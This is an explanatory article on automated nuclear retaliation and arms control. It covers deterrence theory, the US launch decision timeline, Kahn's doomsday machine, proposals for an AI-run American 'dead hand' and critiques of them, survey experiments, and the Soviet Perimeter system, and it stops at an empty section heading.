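# Arms control and automated nuclear retaliation

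## What makes nuclear deterrence stable or unstable?

Automated nuclear retaliation is a nuclear response that begins once certain conditions hold, with few or no human decisions after the attack. The idea dates from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other could destroy its missiles and kill its leaders before anyone gave an order to fire back. The American strategist Herman Kahn imagined the extreme case, a "doomsday machine" that would destroy the world if anyone attacked its owner. The Soviet Union built a more modest system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to transmit launch orders after the leadership is dead. Arms control has mostly dealt with the fears behind such systems and only rarely with the systems themselves.

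Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable harm in return. A first strike is an attack meant to disarm the enemy. A second strike is retaliation by the forces that survive the first, and only the prospect of this retaliation deters an attacker.

### Why survival matters more than numbers

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, a research institute that advised the US military, argued that hydrogen bombs deter an attack only if they can survive it and reach their targets. He thought many Western writers of the 1950s were badly wrong to assume that nobody would dare to attack once both sides had the bombs. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had written that aggression would be folly even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs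 and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere had assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter answered that even if the bombers were at ten different bases, each in a shelter that could withstand anything outside the lip of the bomb crater, the chance that any of them would survive an attack on that scale was about one in a million.

A large nuclear force parked in the open may deter less than a small one that the enemy cannot find, because a single old atomic bomb can destroy a great many modern aircraft and missiles on the ground. Matching the enemy weapon for weapon therefore does not by itself make deterrence stable.

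Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, get a decision to retaliate and communicate it, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defenses there, and destroy its targets in spite of shelters. Failing at any one of these loses the second strike. Automated retaliation addresses the third hurdle, making and communicating the decision. Missile submarines are very good at surviving an attack, but Wohlstetter warned that they and other mobile forces had severe communication problems, since an enemy might jam long-distance signals or destroy the centers that send them. Even a state whose missiles nobody can find has no second strike if the people who would order the launch are dead or cut off.

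Even a good second-strike capability deters an attack only if attacking looks worse than the alternatives. A Soviet government that faced revolt in its satellite states, or that believed an American attack was coming anyway, might judge a surprise attack to be the smaller risk. Deterrence is least stable when each side could destroy the other's retaliatory forces by firing first. Wohlstetter compared this to a gun duel in an old Western, where shooting first is the only reasonable hope of surviving. Protecting the retaliatory forces removes most of the temptation to fire first. It also lets a government hold fire during an ambiguous alarm, because it loses little by waiting.

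### From detection to launch

How long a government can wait depends on the flight time of missiles and on its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the people, sensors, links and procedures that a government uses to warn, order and restrain its nuclear forces. Outsiders know the American system best. Soviet strategy remains largely undocumented, according to *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019), a National Security Archive collection of declassified American records.

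In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Bruce Blair (2019) set out the American launch decision sequence minute by minute for an attack by Russian land-based missiles. Blair had been a launch officer for Minuteman, the American silo-based intercontinental missile, and later became a persistent critic of rapid launch.

- **Detection.** Within a minute of the launch, satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines and send the data to several command centers.
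- **Assessment.** By minute 4, warning teams at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace command, and at Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, must state their confidence that the threat is real. If it is medium or high, officers bring the president and any advisers they can reach into a conference. Ground radars offer a second, independent check between minutes 10 and 15.
- **Decision.** The head of Strategic Command briefs the president by minute 10 on the threat and the possible responses. The president then has until about minute 17.
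- **Order.** The president names an option and proves his or her identity with a code. By minute 20 the Pentagon's war room has sent the launch order.
- **Launch.** Crews check the order against codes in their own safes and unlock the missiles. The silo-based missiles leave between minutes 22 and 27. The first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30.

That leaves seven minutes for the decision. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) both report that experts expect less than ten minutes, while a timeline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, leaves two or three at best. The estimates probably differ because they allow different amounts of time for confirming the attack and getting the president on the line.

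Many people take part in this sequence, but only the president decides whether to retaliate, and nobody else has to consent. The launch crews check that the order is authentic. According to Knight-Boyle, five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch, so the other three could refuse without preventing it. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

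Most of the American force does not need the deadline. In Blair's schedule, the first US submarine missiles leave between minutes 35 and 40, after Russian warheads have begun to explode. Submarines need about 15 minutes to prepare after the order according to Knight-Boyle, or twelve according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate*, compared with two for missiles in silos. Congress asked for a study of the president's decision time, and Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, traced the pressure mainly to those silos. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find and bombers can take off, but silos can't move and the enemy knows where they are.

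The other source of pressure is the command system itself. A president who expects to be dead or out of contact in a few minutes has a reason to order a strike now, whatever the state of the missiles. Submarine-launched missiles add to this pressure because they can arrive sooner than land-based ones. A land-based missile takes a little under half an hour to travel between Russia and the United States. Blair's launch and impact times imply about 10 to 25 minutes for a submarine-launched missile, and one fired from close to the coast could arrive faster. At the short end of that range, the warhead would hit the capital at about the time the president starts to deliberate in the sequence above. Strategists call an attack on leaders and command posts decapitation. Chambers and colleagues considered an attack on the national leadership the most worrisome threat in terms of decision time.

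The United States has tried to guard against the loss of its command centers on the ground by keeping spare command posts. Airborne posts can take over, and one type of aircraft can launch Minuteman missiles itself. These arrangements keep people in the chain of command, so they help only if somebody with the authority to order a launch is still alive and able to reach the posts.

### Which human decisions remain

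A government that fears it will be too slow can launch earlier, let somebody else decide, or arrange for the launch to happen without a decision at the time. The terms for these choices are inconsistent. "Launch on warning" usually means launching after sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. The National Security Archive notes that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it identically to "launch under attack" during the Cold War. The Canadian Pugwash Group's *Launch on Warning* proposed reserving the term for a launch before the enemy has fired anything, but conceded that most writers do not use it that way.

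Launch after impact, or "riding out" the attack, means waiting for the explosions before launching. Predelegation gives subordinates advance authority to use nuclear weapons under defined conditions. A dead man's switch is a mechanism that acts when a person stops sending a signal. Leaders arm a nuclear one beforehand. If contact with them then fails and other conditions hold, the launch goes ahead or the authority to launch passes to a surviving crew. Fully automatic launch also removes the crew.

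| Arrangement | Who judges that the attack is real | Who decides to retaliate | Which human decision disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch after impact | Leaders, with explosions as evidence | Surviving leaders | None, if leaders and communications survive |
| Launch on warning | Officers and leaders, from sensor data alone | Leaders, within minutes | None, but leaders give up the chance to wait for proof |
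| Predelegation | A commander | The same commander, within limits that leaders set earlier | The leaders' decision at the time |
| Dead man's switch | Mostly sensors, together with silence from the leadership | Leaders, in advance, when they arm the system | The leaders' decision at the time, though a crew may keep the last step |
| Fully automatic launch | Sensors and a program | Whoever set the conditions | Every decision after someone activates the system |

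Launch on warning leaves human decision-makers in place, yet it is the most debated arrangement. Starr, Collins and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *New terminology to help prevent accidental nuclear war* that a state that fires before any detonation is acting on an attack that nobody has confirmed. William Odom, then a White House official, complained in 1979 that American warning systems were "just not good enough" for launch on warning, according to a memorandum in the National Security Archive's collection.

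Defenders of launch on warning reply that having the option does not oblige anyone to use it. A directive from President Reagan made it US policy not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", while leaving Soviet planners unsure what the United States would do. Chambers and colleagues similarly recommended keeping the option because Russia would find a disarming strike harder to plan if the US silos might be empty when its warheads arrived. They also noted that officers had correctly identified every past false missile warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision. That record is reassuring about peacetime but is weaker evidence about a war already under way. The study saw the greater risk in wartime, when leaders short of time could misread what the enemy had done or meant to do.

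The table also does not strictly rank the arrangements by danger. Citing Blair, the National Security Archive reports that American commanders with predelegated authority had to wait for confirmation of an attack before acting. After the first explosions, such a commander could know more than a president deciding from a radar track. An arrangement can remove the leader from the decision without removing the evidence, or the reverse.

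A dead man's switch also changes how silence is interpreted. Wohlstetter described the "fail-safe" rule that the US Air Force had recently adopted for its bombers. The aircraft took off on a serious but uncertain alarm and turned back at a set stage unless they received a specific order to continue. A bomber whose radio failed would therefore come home even during a real attack, but the United States would lose the use of only a few aircraft this way. Under the opposite rule, to continue unless recalled, a radio failure during a false alarm could start a war. Wohlstetter reckoned that with many hundreds of aircraft and repeated false alarms, an accidental war would soon become almost certain.

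A dead man's switch brings back something close to the rule he rejected, since loss of contact counts in favor of launching. How dangerous that is depends on whether leaders must arm the system first, whether it needs evidence of actual explosions, and whether a human can still decline to launch.

### Two kinds of stability, and what arms control covers

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when war seems likely. Without it, each side's fear of being attacked can increase the other's, which theorists model as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, called the fear of a preemptive attack "the textbook definition of crisis instability".

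Arms-race stability, which concerns procurement over years rather than decisions made within hours in a crisis, exists when neither side has to keep building weapons to preserve its second strike. Wohlstetter's figures for the late 1950s illustrate its absence. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and equipment, might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and one enemy missile costing perhaps sixteen million could destroy it on the ground. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. A defender who added squadrons for safety would run out of money first, and each new squadron would give the other side a reason to buy more missiles.

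A policy that helps one kind of stability can hurt the other. Launch on warning protects missiles in their silos without the expense of building more, but it makes a crisis more dangerous. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary under President Kennedy, preferred building more missiles to launching on warning. According to a witness whose recollection the National Security Archive cites, he told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy held office, "even if that required a force of 10,000 Minuteman ICBMs".

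Arms control, then, has to mean any restraint or exchange that adversaries adopt to make war between them less likely or less destructive, not only cuts to arsenals. It includes limits on the number or type of weapons, rules about how forces operate, and channels through which governments can warn or reassure each other. Wohlstetter had already covered most of this when he suggested agreements on inspection and reporting, on arms, and on "methods of operating strategic and naval air forces". Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, proposed a still wider range of measures for newer military technologies, from unofficial talks and unilateral steps to confidence-building measures, which reduce misreading without limiting weapons, and formal treaties.

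By this definition, a good agreement may leave many weapons in place. Wohlstetter thought very deep cuts could be the hardest to police. If both sides kept only a small, vulnerable force, or none, a side that hid a handful of missiles would gain an overwhelming advantage, and inspectors could not be sure of finding them. If both sides keep well-protected forces, a violator has to hide far more to benefit from cheating.

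## Why would a state want retaliation to be automatic?

If a nuclear attack comes despite the threat of retaliation, the threat has failed, and carrying it out will not bring anyone back. Herman Kahn described this problem in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage excerpted in John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010). A president whose anger had time to cool would realize that he could not undo the damage, and he might then think it more sensible to make the best of what was left than to take revenge. The attacker could also threaten to destroy the remaining cities if the victim fired back.

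An attacker who foresees all this may doubt that retaliation will come. Strategists call this the credibility problem. It concerns whether leaders would be willing to retaliate, while decapitation concerns whether they would be able to. Automated retaliation attracts states because it doesn't require leaders to be alive or still willing to launch.

The usual answer to a credibility problem is commitment, which means giving up a choice in advance so that the other side knows what will happen. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026) illustrates this with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Governments can make nuclear threats more believable by publicly staking their reputation on them, putting missiles on hair-trigger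 alert or giving launch authority to junior officers. In all these cases, a person still has to decide to launch and may weigh the costs of a nuclear war, which a computer does not do unless somebody programs it to. People would still have to design the automated system and switch it on, and they might keep a way to override it.

Kahn also saw that an enemy could never be sure that retaliation would *not* come. A leader might order it out of desperation or irresponsibility, or somebody might launch by accident. How much this uncertainty helps to deter an attack depends on how certain retaliation has to be.

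### How likely retaliation has to be

Suppose that an attacker gains G if the victim does not retaliate and loses L if it does, both measured against leaving things as they are. Let r be the probability of retaliation, as the attacker sees it. On average the attack is worth (1 − r)G − rL. This is negative, and the attacker does better to stay at home, when

**r > G/(G + L)**

If the gain G is 10 and the loss L is 90, the probability of retaliation r only has to exceed 10/100, or 0.1, to deter an attack. An attacker in this example would have to be at least 90 percent sure of escaping retaliation. The numbers are illustrative, but a low probability of retaliation is enough whenever the loss is much larger than the gain. Kahn similarly wrote that a small risk of utter destruction may deter nations better than the certainty of a lesser punishment.

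Automation is therefore often unnecessary. If the attacker already thinks that human leaders would retaliate with a probability of 0.5, raising that to 0.99 makes no difference to its decision. Automation matters when r would otherwise be too low. Suppose the victim's missiles have a 0.8 chance of surviving, somebody with launch authority has a 0.2 chance of surviving and reaching them, and this person would choose to retaliate half the time. Multiplying these gives an r of 0.08, just below the threshold. A perfectly reliable automatic system would raise it to 0.8. However, if better-protected command posts raised the chance of somebody with launch authority surviving and reaching the missiles to 0.5, r would be 0.2, which is also enough, and people would still make the decision.

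The formula also holds only if the attacker loses nothing by waiting. If the attacker fears an imminent attack and expects to lose C by waiting, r has to exceed (G + C)/(G + L) to deter it. With a C of 30 in the example above, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.4. With a C of 90 it reaches 1, and even certain retaliation would not deter the attack. Making retaliation automatic therefore does little to deter a government that attacks because it is afraid.

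### Automatic threats and threats that leave something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling had another answer to the credibility problem, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". He devoted a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* to it (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960). He later illustrated it with mountaineers, as History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts. Two climbers, roped together at the edge of a crevasse, are arguing about what to do next. Neither can plausibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one of them can move closer to the edge, where both might slip. In the article's similar cliff-edge example, nobody would believe a threat to drag both people over, but a threat to run a 60 percent risk of going over might be believable.

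With a purely automatic threat, a state announces a line and arranges for a launch if the enemy crosses it. As long as the system works perfectly and the enemy stays behind the line, nothing happens. With a threat that leaves something to chance, the danger lasts until one side gives way, even if nobody crosses a line. An analysis in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about military affairs, uses this difference to argue for automation, because the more automatic the response, the less an enemy has to gain from a long standoff to test whether the threat is real.

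No real automatic retaliation system works perfectly, so a government that switches one on creates a risk of accident for everyone else as well as an automatic threat against anyone who crosses a red line. Schwartz and Horowitz pointed out that fear of an accident might make an opponent back down. This would help the government get its way, but only by exposing it to the same accident.

### Kahn's doomsday machine

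Kahn took commitment to its extreme in an essay for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*. He asked readers to imagine that for $10 billion the United States could build a device that would destroy the earth. It would sit thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and to thousands of sensors around the country, and would go off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would automatically kill himself and the whole Soviet population.

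Kahn judged the machine by six criteria for a good deterrent.

| A deterrent should be | Kahn's view of the doomsday machine |
|---|---|
| Frightening | As frightening as anything anyone could devise |
| Inexorable | The trigger signal would travel faster than the blast that might destroy the device, and no human could lose the resolve to use it |
| Persuasive | Even the most simple-minded could understand it |
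| Cheap | Probably cheap compared with existing spending on weapons |
| Not prone to accidents | Too risky to accept, but less so than complicated, dispersed forces such as Minuteman missiles |
| Controllable | Fails, because nobody could intervene |

Kahn's hypothetical Doomsday Machine beat every existing or proposed weapon on the first five of his criteria for a deterrent, but he rejected it because it failed the last, controllability. If deterrence failed, the machine would kill too many people, and do so too automatically. Giving the trigger to human leaders would not solve this, since no Western government would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the whole world.

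Kahn's objection was therefore about scale as well as automation. He thought the United States and its allies had reluctantly accepted that an all-out war might kill one or two hundred million people, but would balk at a system that put one or two billion lives at risk, even if it deterred more reliably. He expected them to seriously consider a weaker deterrent that did less harm when it failed. In two years of briefing people on the idea, Kahn found that senior officers disliked it and senior civilians disliked it even more. Some scientists and engineers were attracted to it, he thought, because they cared only about making deterrence as effective as possible.

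People came to associate Kahn with the machine as if he had recommended it. *Air Force Magazine* printed the book's version of the argument as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014) and explained in an introduction that he was really arguing against the orthodox view of his day, that any nuclear war would be instant, total and unstoppable.

He also considered using the machine against lesser provocations, and called this version the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine". The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union and program the computer to blow up the world if the Soviets violated it. The Soviets would rush to build their own machine and publish their own code, and the first paragraph of each code would probably forbid the other side's machine. Even if only one side had a machine, nobody could write rules clear enough to cover every case, and the first disagreement about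 what a rule meant would end the world.

Under Kahn's "Suicide Pact Machine," each side would leave its own population undefended, and any failure to deter an all-out attack would automatically lead to the destruction of both. An automated launch of an ordinary nuclear arsenal is more like this pact than like the doomsday machine, because the weapons target an enemy and are not designed to kill everyone on earth. Kahn thought the pact had many of the doomsday machine's drawbacks in a milder form, and worried that it had come very close to being official American policy.

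### Why a secret device cannot deter

In the deterrence condition, r is the attacker's estimate. A device that the attacker has never heard of does not change this estimate, however reliable it is, but it still adds the danger of an accidental launch. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. The joke at the end of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which borrowed Kahn's machine, is about a device kept secret in this way. In an excerpt published by WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster, Kahn's former colleague Daniel Ellsberg recalls that the film's Soviet leader had installed the machine before telling anyone about it. A single American bomber, sent by a rogue commander, then sets it off. "The whole point of the Doomsday Machine is lost", Dr. Strangelove complains, "if you keep it a secret!" *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cites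 the line.

For a threat of automatic retaliation to deter, other states have to believe that the device exists. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains why it is hard to convince them. A state will not show its source code to an enemy who might find a weakness in it. If automated threats work, a state also has a reason to pretend that it has automated its forces, because the pretense would bring the benefit without the danger. Other governments would have to judge the claim from intelligence, the stakes, and whether the regime distrusts its own military.

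But an attacker doesn't have to be certain that the machine exists and works for the threat to deter them. With the stakes used above, an attacker who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of this has an r of at least 0.2, twice the threshold. A convincing bluff could therefore deter as well as a real system, without the risk of a false launch.

### When false launches cancel the benefit

Better deterrence is worth having only if the system starts no more wars than it prevents. Suppose that in a serious crisis the chance of a deliberate attack is 0.002, and that automation cuts it to 0.001 but adds a 0.002 chance of a false launch.

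| | Without automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deliberate attack | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Added chance of a false launch | 0 | 0.002 |
| Total | 0.002 | 0.003 |

In this example, automation halves the risk of attack but raises the total risk of nuclear war by half. These numbers are also illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. To break even, automation could add no more than 0.001 to the chance of a false launch, because that is how much it reduces the chance of attack. Even a system that prevented every deliberate attack would increase the total risk if it added more than 0.002, because the chance of attack without it was only 0.002. The better deterrence already works, the more reliable an automatic system has to be to reduce the total risk.

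The result changes if an attack is much more likely. If the chance of attack were 0.2 and automation cut it to 0.1, that reduction would far outweigh an added false-launch risk of 0.002. The case for automation is therefore strongest for a state that thinks it will probably be attacked. But the false-launch risk probably would not stay at 0.002 in such a crisis, when forces are moving and the enemy may be jamming or attacking the sensors. Warning systems have produced false alarms even in peacetime.

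In the 1950s, Kahn asked people to make a similar choice between two systems. No attack could disable the first, but it carried a one percent risk of accidental war. The second was safe from accidents but vulnerable to a clever attack. John Wohlstetter reports that most people chose the second.

### The case for an American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, published by War on the Rocks in August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued for an automated system because of what they called attack-time compression. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States. Ballistic missiles cut that to half an hour or less, and a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes. Stealthy cruise missiles could avoid radar and destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed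 them. An enemy that came to believe the president could not detect an attack, decide and give orders in time might think a first strike could succeed.

They considered three alternatives to automation. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on trucks and trains, but it would have to accept many American deaths and perhaps the loss of its leaders before responding. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an enemy was preparing to attack, but they considered this contrary to American values. Or it could place its own fast missiles near the enemy, in the hope that shared danger would lead to arms control, but this would fail if one nuclear power, such as China, refused to take part.

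Their fourth option was a system based on artificial intelligence. The president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The system would then detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. They said it would be "far more than an automated 'dead man' switch" like Perimeter, because it would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat. As Field observed, it would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion before launching. This amounts to launch on warning without a person to judge the warning. Lowther and McGiffin admitted that artificial intelligence had failed many times and that a nuclear war offers no chance to practice and learn from mistakes. They also said they cared less about which solution the United States chose than about the shrinking time for decisions.

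Critics replied that the danger was not new. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, went through the Russian weapons one by one. Avangard, a hypersonic glider, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more time, although they may not know where it will land. The nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon threatens ports and coastal cities, but it can't reach the headquarters of Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines had been able to hit Washington for decades. Horowitz, whom Field interviewed, thought that the United States could tolerate shorter warning because some of its forces would always survive to retaliate. Lowther and McGiffin had already objected that relying on a second strike means absorbing a first one. That is true, but an automatic launch would not stop the incoming missiles either, so it can save lives only by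 deterring the attack.

The critics' other objection was that such a system would be least reliable when it mattered most. Developers usually train algorithms on large amounts of data, but Horowitz noted that no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so an early-warning algorithm would depend entirely on simulations. O'Brien added that an enemy has a strong incentive to feed false data to American sensors before a crisis, and that the sensors and communication links are vulnerable to attack once a crisis or conventional war begins. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that beat the best players of the board game Go, but Go players can always see every piece. O'Brien suggested cheaper ways to keep leaders in command, such as mobile command posts, mid-air refueling for the president's aircraft, and a sealed letter on each missile submarine with instructions in case the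 government is gone. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, Lowther (2019) replied to the early critics that he and McGiffin had chosen a provocative title to attract readers, and that their argument was more nuanced than the title suggested.

Reiner and Wehsener (2019), in *The Real Value of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command and Control*, took a middle position and called for a debate about individual parts of the command system, which has an estimated 107 to 240 subsystems. They identified 99 from public sources and interviewed experts about them. About 39 percent of these were plausible candidates for deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses large neural networks. Many of the candidates handle tasks such as signal processing and voice communication, far from any decision to launch. Even there, they warned, small errors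 in many subsystems might add up to something serious.

Lowther and McGiffin renewed their proposal in 2024, citing China's nuclear expansion, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, this time describes how the system might work. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and remind the president of the chosen response that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would select that response and authorize the launch itself. During a crisis, the president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary about the change. Several algorithms of different design would perform each task, and a human would step in whenever they disagreed.

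This version avoids the mistake in *Dr. Strangelove*, because the adversary would know about the system. It also answers part of Kahn's complaint about control, since the president could leave the system off in normal times. Kahn had thought a standby system less likely than one that was always on. Lowther and McGiffin also identify a real weakness in current practice, which is that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and might face the decision without ever having practiced it. But rehearsals and advance planning would help just as much in manual mode.

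Automatic mode is the weak point in Lowther and McGiffin's claim that the president, not artificial intelligence, makes the decision. A president can decide in advance how to respond to a certain kind of attack, but nobody can decide in advance whether a particular signal will be a real attack. In automatic mode, only the algorithms determine that. Using several algorithms helps if they make different mistakes, but if they all rely on the same deceived or damaged sensors, they may all produce the same wrong answer, and no human would step in.

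### Experiments with automated threats

No state has openly made an automated nuclear threat in a crisis, so there is no historical evidence of whether one would work. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore ran three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. They asked participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops there.

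In the first experiment reported in the preprint *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), about 400 people received each of two versions of a scenario. In one, Putin makes the final decision. In the other, he has announced that artificial intelligence will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and a computer makes the final decision. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

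| Experiment | Participants | Expected chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Support for crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | About 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher with automation | Lower, but not statistically significant |
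| October 2024 | 117 members of Parliament | About 39 percent in both versions | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |

In the first experiment, the share of people strongly opposed to crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9 percent to 20 percent when the threat was automated. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported crossing it, depending on the version. The second experiment left out the sentences about who or what would make the final decision, because that wording might have exaggerated the effect. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to back down was no longer clear.

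The politicians reacted differently from the public. Automation did not change how likely they thought a Russian nuclear strike was, but it made them less willing to risk one. This does not fit the simple deterrence condition, in which a threat works better only if r rises or the stakes change. Schwartz and Horowitz suggested that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Backing down might also have seemed easier to justify to voters. The study's design may also have affected the result. To get more out of a small sample, the researchers showed every politician both versions in random order, which makes the comparison obvious and may prompt people to answer differently.

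Members of the public, but not the politicians, thought an accidental launch was more likely with automation, by over 13 percentage points in the first experiment. The researchers had also expected an automated threat to make the public more afraid of Russia and more supportive of military spending, which would harm Moscow in the long term. They found no significant effect, perhaps because the ordinary nuclear threat had already alarmed people about as much as possible.

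These results support the commitment argument only in part. Participants were told that the system was real and switched on, which a state would find hardest to prove. The scenario also concerned a threat to protect a conquest against conventional forces, not retaliation for a nuclear attack. It resembles Kahn's Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine in this respect and shares the problem of writing clear rules, since a computer would have to distinguish strike aircraft deployed for war from those deployed for an exercise.

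Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects meaningful but modest and think most leaders would not automate a launch. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, they expect the temptation to be greatest for a state that fears decapitation or a rapid conventional defeat, or that is already losing a conventional war. Better-protected nuclear forces would reassure a government that fears decapitation, but a government that wants to make an offensive threat believable would still be tempted to automate.

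## Did any state build an automatic retaliation system?

The Soviet Union came closest to building one. Its Perimeter system automated almost every step between the leaders' permission and the missile launch, but most of the evidence suggests that a few officers in a bunker still had to make the last decision. Soviet designers also considered a version without the officers, and former officials disagree about whether it went into service.

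Some of the confusion about whether Perimeter is automatic comes from the name, because people describing the same equipment can mean different things by it. Many writers use "Perimeter" or "Dead Hand" for the whole system for retaliating after the leaders are dead. The analyst Pavel Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, uses "Perimeter" only for one part of it, the rockets that broadcast a launch order when other links have failed.

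### Why the Soviet Union wanted it

Early Soviet launch orders traveled from the General Staff to the missile units over the armed forces' general-purpose communications, according to Podvig (2025). The Soviet Union later built a dedicated network, Kazbek. Only the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff have its portable terminals, or "nuclear briefcases". The Russian specialist Leonid Ryabikhin says the rocket forces' central command post is 30 meters underground in the Moscow region. A few warheads on and around Moscow might therefore have killed the leaders and cut their links to the missiles.

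Soviet planners began work on a backup in the 1970s because they feared a decapitation strike, according to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of Vladimir Putin, cites the American nonproliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis, who thinks the leaders of such a hierarchical state always feared that everything below them would collapse if they died. *What is the "Dead Hand" system*, from the Russian business outlet RBC, adds a second reason, that an enemy might jam the normal communication channels. In 1974 the government issued a secret decree ordering the Yuzhnoye design bureau in Ukraine to develop a rocket that could relay the launch order in flight.

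The date of the decree fits a change in Soviet strategy better than it fits the American missiles that accounts of Perimeter often cite. Accurate submarine missiles and the Pershing II missiles that arrived in West Germany in 1983 made decapitation more plausible, but both came years after the decree. Podvig described the change in strategy in a 2019 post on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, drawing on the recollections of Gennady Khromov, an official of the Soviet Military Industrial Commission. After a fierce internal dispute in the late 1960s and early 1970s, the Soviet Union made retaliation after riding out an attack its main option. This strategy required that someone still be able to send an order after the warheads had landed.

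Yuzhnoye flew the command rocket seven times between 1979 and 1986. In November 1984, a command rocket took off near Polotsk in Belarus and passed a launch order to an SS-18 missile at Baikonur in Kazakhstan. The missile's warhead then hit a test range in Kamchatka. The system went on duty in January 1985.

### How it works, step by step

The fullest public account of the sequence comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter and described it to *Wired* in 2009. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* repeats his description. The first and last steps come from Podvig's work.

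- **Warning.** Satellites and radars report incoming missiles. Computers process the data, and officers assess the result.
- **Activation.** The leadership issues a "preliminary command". This makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order, and it allows reserve command posts to retaliate on their own if certain conditions hold. People decide this, and it may be the last thing the leaders decide.
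- **Search for explosions.** A network of sensors looks for the seismic shock, radiation and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. A machine does this.
- **Check on the General Staff.** If the sensors find an explosion, the system tests its links to the General Staff's war room. If the links work and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, it shuts down, because officials who can order a counterattack are presumably alive. A machine applies this rule too.
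- **Transfer of authority.** If the links are dead, the power to launch passes straight to the duty crew in a protected bunker, bypassing the usual chain of command. The leaders agreed to this in advance, and a machine determines when it happens.
- **Decision in the bunker.** The crew decides whether to launch the command rockets. The journalist David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand* (2009), described three duty officers in a deep underground sphere. This is the step that a fully automatic version would remove.
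- **Command rockets.** Each carries a radio transmitter in place of a warhead and broadcasts the order as it flies across the country. The surviving silo-based missiles launch automatically, without any action by their own crews. Later versions can also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

The last step gives the bunker crew unusual power, because once the command rockets are in the air, nobody at the Soviet silos has to turn a key. An American launch order, by contrast, goes to many crews, some of whom could refuse.

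The accounts differ on when activation happens. Yarynich spoke of a senior official switching the system on in a crisis. Podvig thinks the leadership would normally issue the preliminary command only after the early-warning system had detected an attack, so the system would be active for minutes rather than days. He also says nobody could skip this stage, and that the designers made sure the general secretary could not order a launch alone.

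### What former officials said about full automation

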